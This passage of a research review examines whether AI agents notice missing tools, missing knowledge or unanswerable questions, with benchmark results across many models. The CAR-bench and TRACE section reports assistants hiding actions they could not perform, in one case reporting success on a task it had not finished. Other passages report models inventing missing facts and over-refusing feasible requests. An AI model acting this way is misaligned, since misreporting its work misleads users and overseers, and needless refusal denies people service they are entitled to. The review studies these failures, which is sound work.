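| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 | 7.2 | 471 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% | 3.6 | 9.8 | 663 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 3.0 | 8.8 | 617 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% | 3.8 | 10.3 | 740 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 2.4 | 8.7 | 604 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 58.4% | 61.1% | 2.5 | 8.6 | 623 |
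| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 1.8 | 8.9 | 705 |

Models that complete more tasks are not better at noticing impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate but carried on with more than half of the impossible tasks, while the two models that stopped most reliably on those tasks had the lowest success rates. This may be because a persistent model solves more hard tasks but also gives up on fewer impossible ones.

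The prompt used to measure these rates strongly encouraged models to check for missing tools. It asked for a feasibility judgment and a stop signal, and it told models not to fill in for a missing tool from their own knowledge or attempt workarounds with unrelated tools. These instructions remove most of the judgment from step 4, since the agent no longer has to decide whether an imperfect substitute would satisfy the user. The scoring was also lenient about timing, because an agent counted as having noticed if its final response contained the stop signal, even if it had made several calls before giving up.

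The false continue rate mixes failures to notice a missing tool with failures to report it in the required form. Cheng and colleagues accepted some equivalent phrases, such as a statement that the required tool is not available, but some replies scored as carrying on may still have come from agents that noticed the tool was missing. In the runs of Qwen3.5-397B that they read, the model tended to add helpful elaborations, such as a list of outside services the user could try, when it wrote out a chain of thought before answering. Without this reasoning, it was more likely to say briefly that it had no such tool. An agent that recommends outside services has probably noticed that it lacks the required tool.

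This may explain why reasoning helped some models and not others. Reasoning lowered the rate from 75.7% to 61.1% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 72.4% to 57.8% for Qwen3.5-122B. For Qwen3.5-397B it raised the rate from 40.0% to 44.7%, almost entirely because of StableToolBench, where the rate rose from 25.0% to 42.0%.

Size has no consistent effect either. Cheng and colleagues describe steady improvement with size among the Qwen3.5 models, but in their results the 27B model did better than the 35B and 122B models. (Those two use only 3 and 10 billion of their parameters at a time, so total size is a poor guide to how much computation they do.) In the Llama 3.1 family, the false continue rate rose by 29.3% between the 70B and 405B models, because the larger model tended to offer partial answers and conditional suggestions where the smaller one refused. FAIL-TaLMs had found the same reversal with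 a different question and different tasks, so it is less likely to be an accident of one benchmark. Both results suggest that how a developer trains a family of models matters more than size.

The most extreme results come from τ-bench, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on with 106 of 107 infeasible tasks and only GPT-OSS-120B did so on fewer than 35%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that long chains of dependent steps make the missing tool harder to notice. A customer service agent can also do a lot before it needs the missing tool, such as looking up the customer and reading the order. The Lisbon agent can likewise do twenty steps of useful searching before it needs to pay.

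### Did models complete impossible tasks from memory?

Cheng and colleagues also report that models often completed infeasible tasks correctly (223 times for GPT-5.5 and 678 for Qwen3.5-9B). They suggest that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks during training. If so, existing benchmarks would overstate what agents can do.

Those numbers are identical to the numbers of infeasible tasks the two models carried on with, and the same holds for the other seven models on every collection. If the numbers were right, no model that carried on would ever have failed, but the paper also reports the average number of tokens models used when they carried on and failed. Most likely, the table of "correct completions" counts every run in which a model didn't stop.

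The researchers read 100 of these cases and found that in 91 the model had given a final answer without calling any required tool. It may have memorised those answers, worked them out correctly from general knowledge, or invented them. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check which answers were right and then test the model on new tasks that can't have been in its training data.

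### What carrying on costs

For a model that stops on some infeasible tasks and carries on with the rest, the cost of 100 such tasks is:

(100 − FCR) × (tokens per stop) + FCR × (tokens per failed run)

For GPT-5.5, this is 76.5 × 1,300 + 23.5 × 6,000, or about 240,000 tokens. If it had stopped every time, it would have used 130,000. For Qwen3.5-9B, the corresponding figures are about 705,000 and 180,000. These are rough estimates because they multiply averages taken over four collections that differ in both token use and false continue rate.

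Failed runs used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as runs where the model stopped, well below the more than tenfold difference in the paper's opening illustration. GPT-5.5 noticed missing tools most often, but GPT-OSS-120B used slightly fewer tokens because its failed runs were short. Even Qwen3.5-9B would save only about 5,000 tokens per infeasible task if it always noticed the missing tool.

### Giving the comparison to a separate planner

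The lowest false continue rates came from pairs of models, in which a planner broke the task down and named the capabilities it required, and an executor then called the tools. Eight such pairs had rates between 2.6% and 19.6%. The best pair used Qwen3.5-122B as the planner and GPT-OSS-120B as the executor.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the planning stage, which makes a model do the first steps of the comparison before it can act. Which model planned mattered more than which model executed. With GPT-OSS-120B as the executor, the rate was 12.6% when GPT-5.5 planned and 2.6% when Qwen3.5-122B planned.

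The paper's introduction overstates the average effect. It says that such architectures cut the average false continue rate from 54.6% to 17.5%, but 54.6% is the rate of DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone, and 17.5% is its rate when GPT-5.5 plans for it. Some of that fall comes from adding GPT-5.5, whose own rate was only 23.5%. A fairer comparison is between the four models used in the pairs, which averaged 40.1% on their own, and the eight pairs, which averaged 11.9%, still a large reduction.

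It is less clear that the planners were better at telling possible tasks from impossible ones. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of infeasible tasks, far more than GPT-5.5, yet it was the better planner. If Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-OSS-120B had judged independently, each as it did alone, both would have carried on with about 14% of these tasks (57.8% of 24.3%). The pair's actual rate was 2.6%, so having two models that can each stop a task doesn't account for the result. The planning role must have changed how Qwen3.5-122B judged. It may have made the model compare requirements with tools more carefully, or just made it more likely to declare any task impossible.

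Running the pairs on feasible tasks would show whether the planner is merely quick to stop, because such a planner would stop on those tasks too. According to an appendix to the paper, the researchers ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks. To calculate a combined score for both kinds of task, they assumed that each pair would complete feasible tasks as often as its executor did alone, and so that the planner would never wrongly stop one. On that score, the pair best at noticing infeasible tasks gets 67.7%, compared with 60.7% for GPT-OSS-120B alone. This advantage would disappear if the planner wrongly stopped about a fifth of the tasks that GPT-OSS-120B would have completed.

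The human check hints that some stops were wrong. About 5% of the supposedly infeasible tasks could still be done, so a perfect judge would have continued with that share, whereas this pair continued with 2.6%. Excluding the five doubtful cases for which the annotators gave no clear reason lowers the 5% to 3.5%, which is still above 2.6%. The evidence is weak because the sample was small and the prompt's ban on workarounds may have justified some of these stops.

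False stops are a real risk in systems adjusted to admit their limits. *When2Call* (2025) tested models on about 1,300 questions that called for a tool the model had. Llama 3.1 70B never claimed to be unable to answer. A version of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral-NeMo model trained on examples of the right behaviour made that mistake nine times in 1,295. Another version, trained on preferences between better and worse responses, made it 138 times (about 11%). A planner that behaved like the second version would have an excellent false continue rate but would turn away that share of the customers it could serve.

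A developer can check how often a planner refuses feasible requests by running it on a few hundred past requests that the agent completed. The same trial would show how much planning adds to the cost of ordinary work. For most pairs, stopping cost no more than it did for the planner alone, but a planner also reads and writes text for every feasible task, and the study doesn't report that cost.

### When nobody asks

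Yang and colleagues directly compared how well models notice a missing tool when asked and when not asked, though only for two older models. In one test they asked GPT-4 whether it could meet a request, and in the other they let it continue the conversation and checked whether it called a tool. On API-Bank requests with replaced tools, its accuracy was 87.9% when asked and 80.5% when not. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers counted any reply without a tool call as a judgment that no tool would do, even if the model had made up an answer.

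*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) is a harder test of unprompted noticing. It simulates an in-car assistant with 58 tools and 19 rules to follow, and a language model plays the driver. In 90 of the tasks, the researchers removed a tool, one of a tool's parameters or part of a tool's result. The driver makes the request as usual, and the agent succeeds only if it admits what it can't do, breaks no rule and makes no invalid call.

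GPT-5 succeeded in 74% of single attempts. Over three attempts, it succeeded at least once on 82% of the tasks but all three times on only 60%, so on 22% of the tasks it noticed the gap in some attempts and missed it in others. It also completed 76% of ordinary tasks on a single attempt, so it wasn't just refusing everything. Kirmayr and colleagues read through five rounds of GPT-5's failures and found eight tasks on which the simulated driver's mistakes were the only cause.

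Most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks were omissions. In about 70% of those the researchers analysed, it concealed that it couldn't perform a secondary action, such as a weather check that the rules require before the sunroof opens. The driver never asked for a weather check, so the result doesn't show that it was skipped.

*TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a full example with the newer GPT-5.5. A driver with foggy windows asks the assistant to close them and turn on the front defroster. A rule in the prompt requires the assistant, when it turns on the defroster, to also raise the fan to level 2, direct air at the windscreen and switch on the air conditioning. The fan control is missing from the tool list. GPT-5.5 closed the windows, turned on the defroster and the air conditioning, and reported success, although the fan was still at zero. It had both the rule and the tool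 list, but the request mentioned only the windows and the defroster, and it had a tool for each.

The harness gave no warning because the agent never tried to use the fan control. Calling a tool that doesn't exist would have produced an error, but capable models rarely do this. *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent …* (Akash and Gupta) reports no such calls among 2,599 by five Anthropic models, and a rate of at most 1.87% in the Qwen3 family. When an agent skips the step instead, the log shows no error, which is one of the signs that might have alerted a developer, or the agent itself, to the missing tool.

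Newer models do better on this test. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on 73.5% of tasks with something removed, compared with the 60% that Kirmayr and colleagues had found for GPT-5. The two teams ran the benchmark separately, so the comparison is approximate.

Wu and colleagues then gave the agent a set of short written guides, each covering one kind of operation. A second model wrote the guides by comparing successful and failed runs, and the agent chose the relevant ones at each turn. When GPT-5.5 had the defrosting guide loaded, it closed the windows, checked the climate settings and told the driver that it couldn't turn on the defroster because it had no way to raise the fan. The guide repeated a requirement that was already in the prompt, but the agent received it while deciding what the task involved.

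With the guides, GPT-5.5's rate of success in all three attempts rose to about 94% or 95% on tasks with something removed. That overstates the benefit, since the researchers had refined the guides on the same tasks. On 30 unseen tasks, a later model, GPT-5.6-Sol, completed 15 (50%) in all three attempts without the guides and 21 (70%) with them. The estimated cost of each attempt rose by 59%.

Guides like these help only with requirements that someone has already identified or that an earlier run has revealed. Like FeasiGen, they also assume a fixed tool list. If the agent can search a larger catalogue, it should look there for the missing tool before stopping.

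## Noticing missing knowledge and omitted information

An agent can compare a request with its tool list, but it has no list of the facts it knows. A model's knowledge is spread across its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the model can't search them for a particular fact, such as whether a Lisbon hotel has a lift. It can notice that a fact is missing only if failing to recall it leaves a trace in its internal activity. Researchers have found one such trace, which depends on whether the model recognises a name.

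### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two small versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. At the end of each name, they recorded the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. To separate these concepts, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept.

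For each feature, they calculated a separation score:

*s* = (share of unknown names that activate the feature) − (share of known names that activate it)

A feature scoring 1 would respond to every unknown name and no known ones. Ferrando and colleagues chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types of item, so it had to work for songs as well as players. The chosen feature responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and a nonexistent film, *20 Angry Men*. A matching "known" feature responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*.

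These features also influence what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model declined almost every question about unknown items, and even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature led it to invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had to add a signal about twice as strong as the model's entire normal state at that point, so the experiment doesn't show how much the features influence the model in ordinary use.

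When the researchers asked the smaller Gemma model "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Its internal state distinguished known names from unknown ones better than its answers did.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

Recognising a name differs from knowing a particular fact about the person or thing it refers to. In 2025, researchers traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote a reply such as "I can't answer that" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because it doesn't recognise the name, but it answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan.

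This arrangement fails when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. His name had activated some of the "known" features, which suppressed the refusal. When the researchers weakened those features enough, the model declined to answer. The explanation is incomplete, since these interventions also had to be strong, and some didn't work as expected. For example, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

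A small follow-up experiment, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, also suggests that a model can recognize an entity and still be wrong about it. When prompted in Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet steering the recognition features still worked. The Lisbon agent could make the same kind of mistake about a well-known hotel that closed last month, because the hotel's name would still be familiar to the model.

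A signal about the question, not only the name, would be more useful. Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate in a related model, Gemma 2B IT: a feature measured just before the model begins to answer. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, the feature indicates more uncertainty for the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors of this kind can also estimate whether a model needs a tool.

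Even a perfect detector would need a cue in the text. It would miss the airline's new registration requirement because the user's request contains nothing about registration.

### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes the problem is in the question itself. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets and sorted the unanswerable ones into six kinds. The examples in the table are new and based on the Lisbon trip.

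| Kind of question | Why the model should hold back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | Which Lisbon hotel will be the most popular in 2060? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When does the train from Lisbon to Madeira leave? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Is the hotel still open? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal taste | Which is the most beautiful part of Lisbon? |
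| Underspecified context | A necessary detail is missing | A room costs €90 a night. What will the stay cost? |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user wants | Is the other one better? |

The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Kirichenko and colleagues counted caveats and partial answers as abstention, a more lenient rule than the one in *AgentAbstain*. A small language model scored the responses and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

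Models' success at abstaining ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Greater accuracy didn't reliably help either. On questions whose answers had changed since training, models that answered more of the other questions correctly tended to abstain less.

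In the best-known result, training models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer reduced abstention by 24% on average, including on the mathematical and scientific questions that such training targets. This average comes from only two comparisons, one between a Llama model and a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and one between a Qwen model and its reasoning version, s1.1. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. A later section discusses why reasoning training might have this effect.

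A system prompt that described when to abstain improved the scores of both reasoning and ordinary models, without making them refuse many more answerable questions. This suggests that in some of the original failures, the models did not notice or report a problem because they had not been prompted to. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

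### Recognising the problem and answering anyway

The chains of thought in that study often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at this mismatch in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact. They told the models to make no extra assumptions and to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems.

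In some failed runs, they invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge. In the others, they repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information.

Liu and colleagues offer evidence that the models had recognised that the questions were unanswerable. They interrupted the models' reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs where the model had kept repeating its reasoning, it then correctly abstained. They also asked the model to explain why the question was unanswerable, and it often gave the right reason. These explanations are weak evidence, because the request reveals that the question is unanswerable.

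Third, they trained simple classifiers to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using only the model's internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But by then the model may already have written that something was missing, and the classifier could be picking up traces of that text. A classifier can also find information that the model never uses.

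Liu and colleagues provide better evidence through an intervention. They monitored the model's internal activity for signs that a problem was unsolvable and encouraged the model to abstain when those signs appeared.

| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems, before and after | Solved the solvable problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
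| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, while accuracy on solvable problems never fell by more than 2.5 points. If the intervention had only made the models more reluctant to answer, that accuracy should have fallen much further. So for many of these problems, the model had detected that information was missing but failed to act on it.

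### Newer models

Models from 2026 still differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. When the correct option was present, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%.

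Removing the correct option changed these abstention rates much less than one might expect. The largest increases were 11.1 percentage points for Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, and the change was statistically reliable for only two of the eight models. Astra therefore abstained on about 74% of the questions that had no right answer, compared with 63% when the correct option was present. GPT-5.6 Sol must still have chosen a wrong option on at least 88% of the questions that had no right answer.

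A small increase doesn't always mean that a model overlooked something it could have noticed. A model that never knew the answer can't notice that it is missing, and may already have abstained for that reason. This doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose an option almost every time. It either failed to notice that no option was right or picked one anyway.

Earlier in the year, *Abstain-R1* (2026) reported that larger models and stronger reasoners were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. The damage from reasoning training can be avoided, however. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models got better at abstaining on underspecified tasks when they were rewarded for reasoning efficiently.

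### Is the question at fault, or the model?

Tests of abstention often treat every "I don't know" alike. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has only two classes of question, answerable and unanswerable. It has no separate class for questions that have an answer the model can't find. An agent needs the distinction because the two cases call for different actions. It should ask the user for travel dates they haven't given, but look up whether the hotel has a lift if it doesn't know.

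Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 models could distinguish flawed questions from sound ones that were too hard for them. Each model had to answer the question, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was flawed, or reply "Model Uncertain" if it was sound but too hard. A question counted as too hard for a model only if that model failed to answer it correctly, so the correct reply could differ between models.

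Models mistook flaws in a question for their own shortcomings, and vice versa. One problem compared how much chocolate two people make but gave no amount for either. Models often introduced symbols for the unknown amounts and then attributed the lack of values to their own failure to find them. Another question asked which joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons before a certain date. It has a definite answer, but models that lacked it often called the question vague.

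Ren and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each kind of uncertainty and averaged the two. On questions that required knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for faulty questions but only 29.0 for its own limits, an average of 50.5. By the paper's formula, a model that always attributed its uncertainty to the question would score 66.7 and 0, so Gemini's 72.0 is less impressive than it looks. A model that refused every question and chose the reason at random would average 50. Gemini's 29.0 also reflects cases where it gave a wrong answer without expressing uncertainty, so it doesn't measure only confusion about the cause.

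The paper concludes that thinking before answering often makes this judgment worse. Its results for the five sizes of Qwen3 show a more specific pattern:

| Qwen3 model | Knowledge questions, without and with thinking | Mathematics questions, without and with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 32.3 → 35.1 | 36.4 → 25.6 |
| 4B | 37.6 → 38.4 | 45.9 → 35.8 |
| 8B | 36.9 → 48.2 | 48.8 → 33.0 |
| 32B | 64.6 → 69.0 | 64.5 → 48.9 |
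| 235B | 63.2 → 54.2 | 77.6 → 34.1 |

Thinking improved the average score on knowledge questions for four of the five models and lowered it on mathematics questions for all five. With thinking, the largest model scored zero for recognising its own limits in mathematics. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning teaches a model to act as if a solution exists, so when it can't find one, it attributes the failure to the question. The scores with and without thinking aren't quite comparable, because thinking also changed which questions most of the models got wrong, and the ones they still got wrong were probably harder.

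Training on altered mathematics problems raised the 4B model's average on mathematics from 45.9 to 61.0 without reducing its accuracy. But the researchers exclude cases with both kinds of uncertainty, such as a question so difficult that the model can't tell something is missing. The Lisbon agent faces such a case if it doesn't know enough about the airline's rules to see that the request is incomplete.

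### Finding what a text leaves out

A model may also miss a gap that it could find just by comparing two texts. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked them to list exactly what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched on, scored 71.2% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. No model scored above 40% on the software changes. Thinking raised Gemini's score by 7.6 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 2.7, but used about 8,000 extra tokens per document, more than both versions of the document combined. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because consecutive gaps are easier to fill together.

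Models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on software changes. Their average score on the same two kinds of document was about 57 points lower for deletions. Part of this gap may be because the inserted lines would have stood out by their subject, while a poem with a line missing may still read smoothly.

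Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. At each step, the model forms a query, compares it with a key for every earlier position, and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. A line deleted from the copy has no keys there for a query to match, unlike an inserted line.

To test this idea, they marked each deletion with a placeholder, either the words "missing line" or a row of underlines.

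| Model | Score without placeholders | Score with "missing line" | Score with underlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% | 46.5% |

The paper describes the average gain as 35.7%, which is relative to the original scores. In absolute terms, it is about 16 points.

The result fits the attention hypothesis but doesn't establish it. A placeholder gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows where each gap is and how many there are, so the model only has to look up what belongs in each place. That would make the task easier for people too, and they don't read with a transformer's attention mechanism. The deleted lines also still have keys in the original document, so a model could in principle look for each original line in the copy. And GPT-4.1-mini scored only 52.1% even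 with the clearer placeholder, so an absent key can't be its only difficulty.

These scores are probably out of date. The leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, has the same 2025 models at the top, and current models may do much better. An agent that can run code can also find omissions with a simple program that compares two documents line by line.

### When there is no original to compare with

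AbsenceBench supplies the original document, so a program can find omissions by comparing it with the edited version. A program cannot find a missing tool this way, because an agent sees only the tools it has, and no document lists all the tools its task requires. The agent has to write the complete list itself, and any requirement it overlooks will be missing from both lists.

A study of medical records comes closer to this situation. Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes often leaves things out, so companies use a second language model, called a judge, to check the notes against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one that had a single error. They checked how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score, which would happen half the time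 by chance.

Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79% to 94% when the researchers had added or altered something, but only 50% to 63% when they had removed something. When the judges saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, no design reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than perfect ones. Different wording, voting among several judgments and automatic prompt optimisation mostly changed how readily the judges flagged notes. People may not share this weakness, as Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

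Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and checked each one against the note. This replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with closed ones, such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" A version with separate steps for listing and checking caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the complete ones. A version that did everything in a single prompt caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both missed most omissions and did badly when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere.

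An agent follows much the same procedure when it matches each requirement of a task to a tool. But the judge has an easier task, because the transcript contains every fact the judge should list. The Lisbon request doesn't contain everything the trip requires, so the agent has to supply the rest from its own knowledge.

### Certificates of ignorance

In *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, Sahoo (2026) tried to train a model to describe gaps in its knowledge. When the model can't answer a question, it fills in a form with four fields: the area of knowledge that is missing, the concepts an answer would need, a search query that might find them, and how confident the model is that it doesn't know. An agent could send the query to a search engine. The form is a little like a placeholder in AbsenceBench because it gives the model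 a specific place to write what is missing.

Sahoo used Qwen3-14B to write 7,347 questions that each combined two of seven fields, such as biology and economics. Sahoo then trained the same model, rewarding it for search queries that overlapped with the expected concepts, for naming at least three concepts and for following the format. After training, 99.46% of its certificates were correctly formatted, and their average "specificity" was 0.967 out of 1. But that score only counts concepts, and any four earn full marks, relevant or not. On a test of overlap with the expected concepts, the trained model scored 0.0436 and the original 0.0421, with improvement on only 27 of 100 questions.

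More basically, the study doesn't establish that the model was ignorant of anything. Qwen3-14B wrote the questions, so it could already represent both fields and the connection between them. Sahoo trained a separate classifier to tell such questions from ordinary ones by how much the model's answers varied when the wording changed. The classifier was right 44.9% of the time in a three-way choice, against 33.3% for guessing. The trained model also wrote a certificate for every test question, and the study doesn't report whether it would withhold one when it knew the answer. The results show that a model can learn to write certificates about its ignorance, but not that it can tell when one applies.

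Someone with different information may be better able to notice what a model is missing. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B could predict from hospital records which of 300 patients would develop a kidney injury. Without examples, the model was right 49% of the time and identified none of the patients who developed one, yet its stated confidence averaged 86%. Four worked examples raised its accuracy to 68% and its confidence to 94%, but its confidence was almost the same for patients whose outcomes were easy or hard to predict.

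The researchers then compared its reasons with those of a conventional statistical model trained on 8,000 other hospital admissions. Disagreements between the two helped predict when the language model was wrong. Given one right and one wrong prediction, this method ranked the right one as more reliable 71% of the time, compared with 53% for the language model's own confidence. But the method needs a second model already trained on labelled cases of the same task, and the developer of a general-purpose agent will rarely have one for every task users bring.

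## Judging when a task exceeds the model's own ability

Suppose the Lisbon agent has to book six travellers from four cities on one budget, and it has every tool it needs, including a calculator. It may still add up the fares without the calculator and get the total wrong, because it didn't recognise that the sum was too hard for it. Researchers call this tool underuse. The opposite mistake, tool overuse, is calling the calculator for a sum that the model would always get right. Telling the two mistakes apart requires knowing what the model can do without the tool.

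### When a tool is necessary

Many earlier tests had people or a strong model decide once, for all models, whether a question needed a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines tool necessity separately for each model. The model answers a question ten times without tools, and the tool counts as unnecessary for that model only if all ten answers are right.

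If a strong model gives the correct answer to 867 × 671, 581,757, in all ten runs and a weaker one does so in seven, only the weaker model needs a calculator. It usually gets the product right, but a user who needs a correct answer can't rely on it.

Chance affects the label when a question is close to the limit of a model's ability. A model that is right with probability *p* passes the test with probability *p*¹⁰, so one that is right 95% of the time fails the test about 40% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time fails it about 10% of the time. Increasing the number of runs from five to fifteen also raised the share of arithmetic problems labeled as needing a calculator from 26.2% to 34.7%, averaged over four models. The test requires knowing the right answers in advance, so an agent can't apply it to a new request.

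### How often calls match needs

Cheng and colleagues tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator, and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, with a search tool. A mismatch occurs when a model doesn't make a call it needs or makes one it doesn't need. Mismatches occurred on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the TruthfulQA questions. The call rates in this table come from the paper's counts.

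| Model | Arithmetic: called when needed | Arithmetic: called when not needed | Arithmetic: mismatch | TruthfulQA: called when needed | TruthfulQA: called when not needed | TruthfulQA: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

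Every model except Qwen3-8B on arithmetic skipped more than half of the tool calls it needed. Llama 3.2 3B used the calculator more often on problems it could solve alone than on those it couldn't.

In seven of the eight cases, a model that never called a tool would have had fewer mismatches. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for only about 14% of the arithmetic problems, so never calling it would have reduced the mismatch from 41.7% to about 14%. But this comparison treats an unneeded call as being as bad as a missed one, even though an unneeded calculation does very little harm and a wrong total could put six travellers over budget.

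### Whether a call would help

A model may need help that the tool can't give. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates need from utility and affordability. Let *s*₀ be the model's score on a question without the tool and *s*₁ its score with the tool, both between 0 and 1. The model needs the tool if *s*₀ falls below an acceptable standard. The tool's utility is the difference *s*₁ − *s*₀, which can be negative. Utility can't exceed 1 − *s*₀, so a model that already answers perfectly has nothing to gain. A call is affordable if its utility justifies its cost, so an agent with a budget of *K* calls should use them on the *K* questions where utility is highest.

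They tested seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. In one task, the model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations, and another model checked the claims against the web. GPT-5.5 scored as follows:

| Policy | Share of questions with a search | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 0.85 |
| Always search | 100% | 0.86 |
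| Let the model decide | 32% | 0.85 |
| Choose the better result in hindsight | 39% | 0.94 |

GPT-5.5 searched almost as often as the hindsight policy but gained nothing from it. Searching for a random third of the names would have given about the same score. However, the 0.94 overstates what better judgment could achieve, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run and the checking is imperfect. Picking the higher of two scores for each question would therefore look like an improvement even if searching made no difference.

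Searching can also make an answer worse. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B about "Sky Blue", it described the colour and scored 1. Given search results, it wrote about two football clubs, in Coventry and New Jersey, and scored 0.58. Searching helped the model with 44% of the 350 names where it needed help, and lowered its score on 32% of the 150 where it didn't.

Llama 3.2 3B was right to seek help on word problems with large numbers, but it didn't benefit from the calculator it was given. It solved 18% of the problems alone and only 2% when it had to use the calculator. When it could choose, it called the calculator on 97% of the problems and again solved 2%.

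### Calling tools too often

Much stronger models still overuse tools. GPT-5.5 got 99% of one set of multiplications right without a calculator, but when it had one, it used it for 66% of them.

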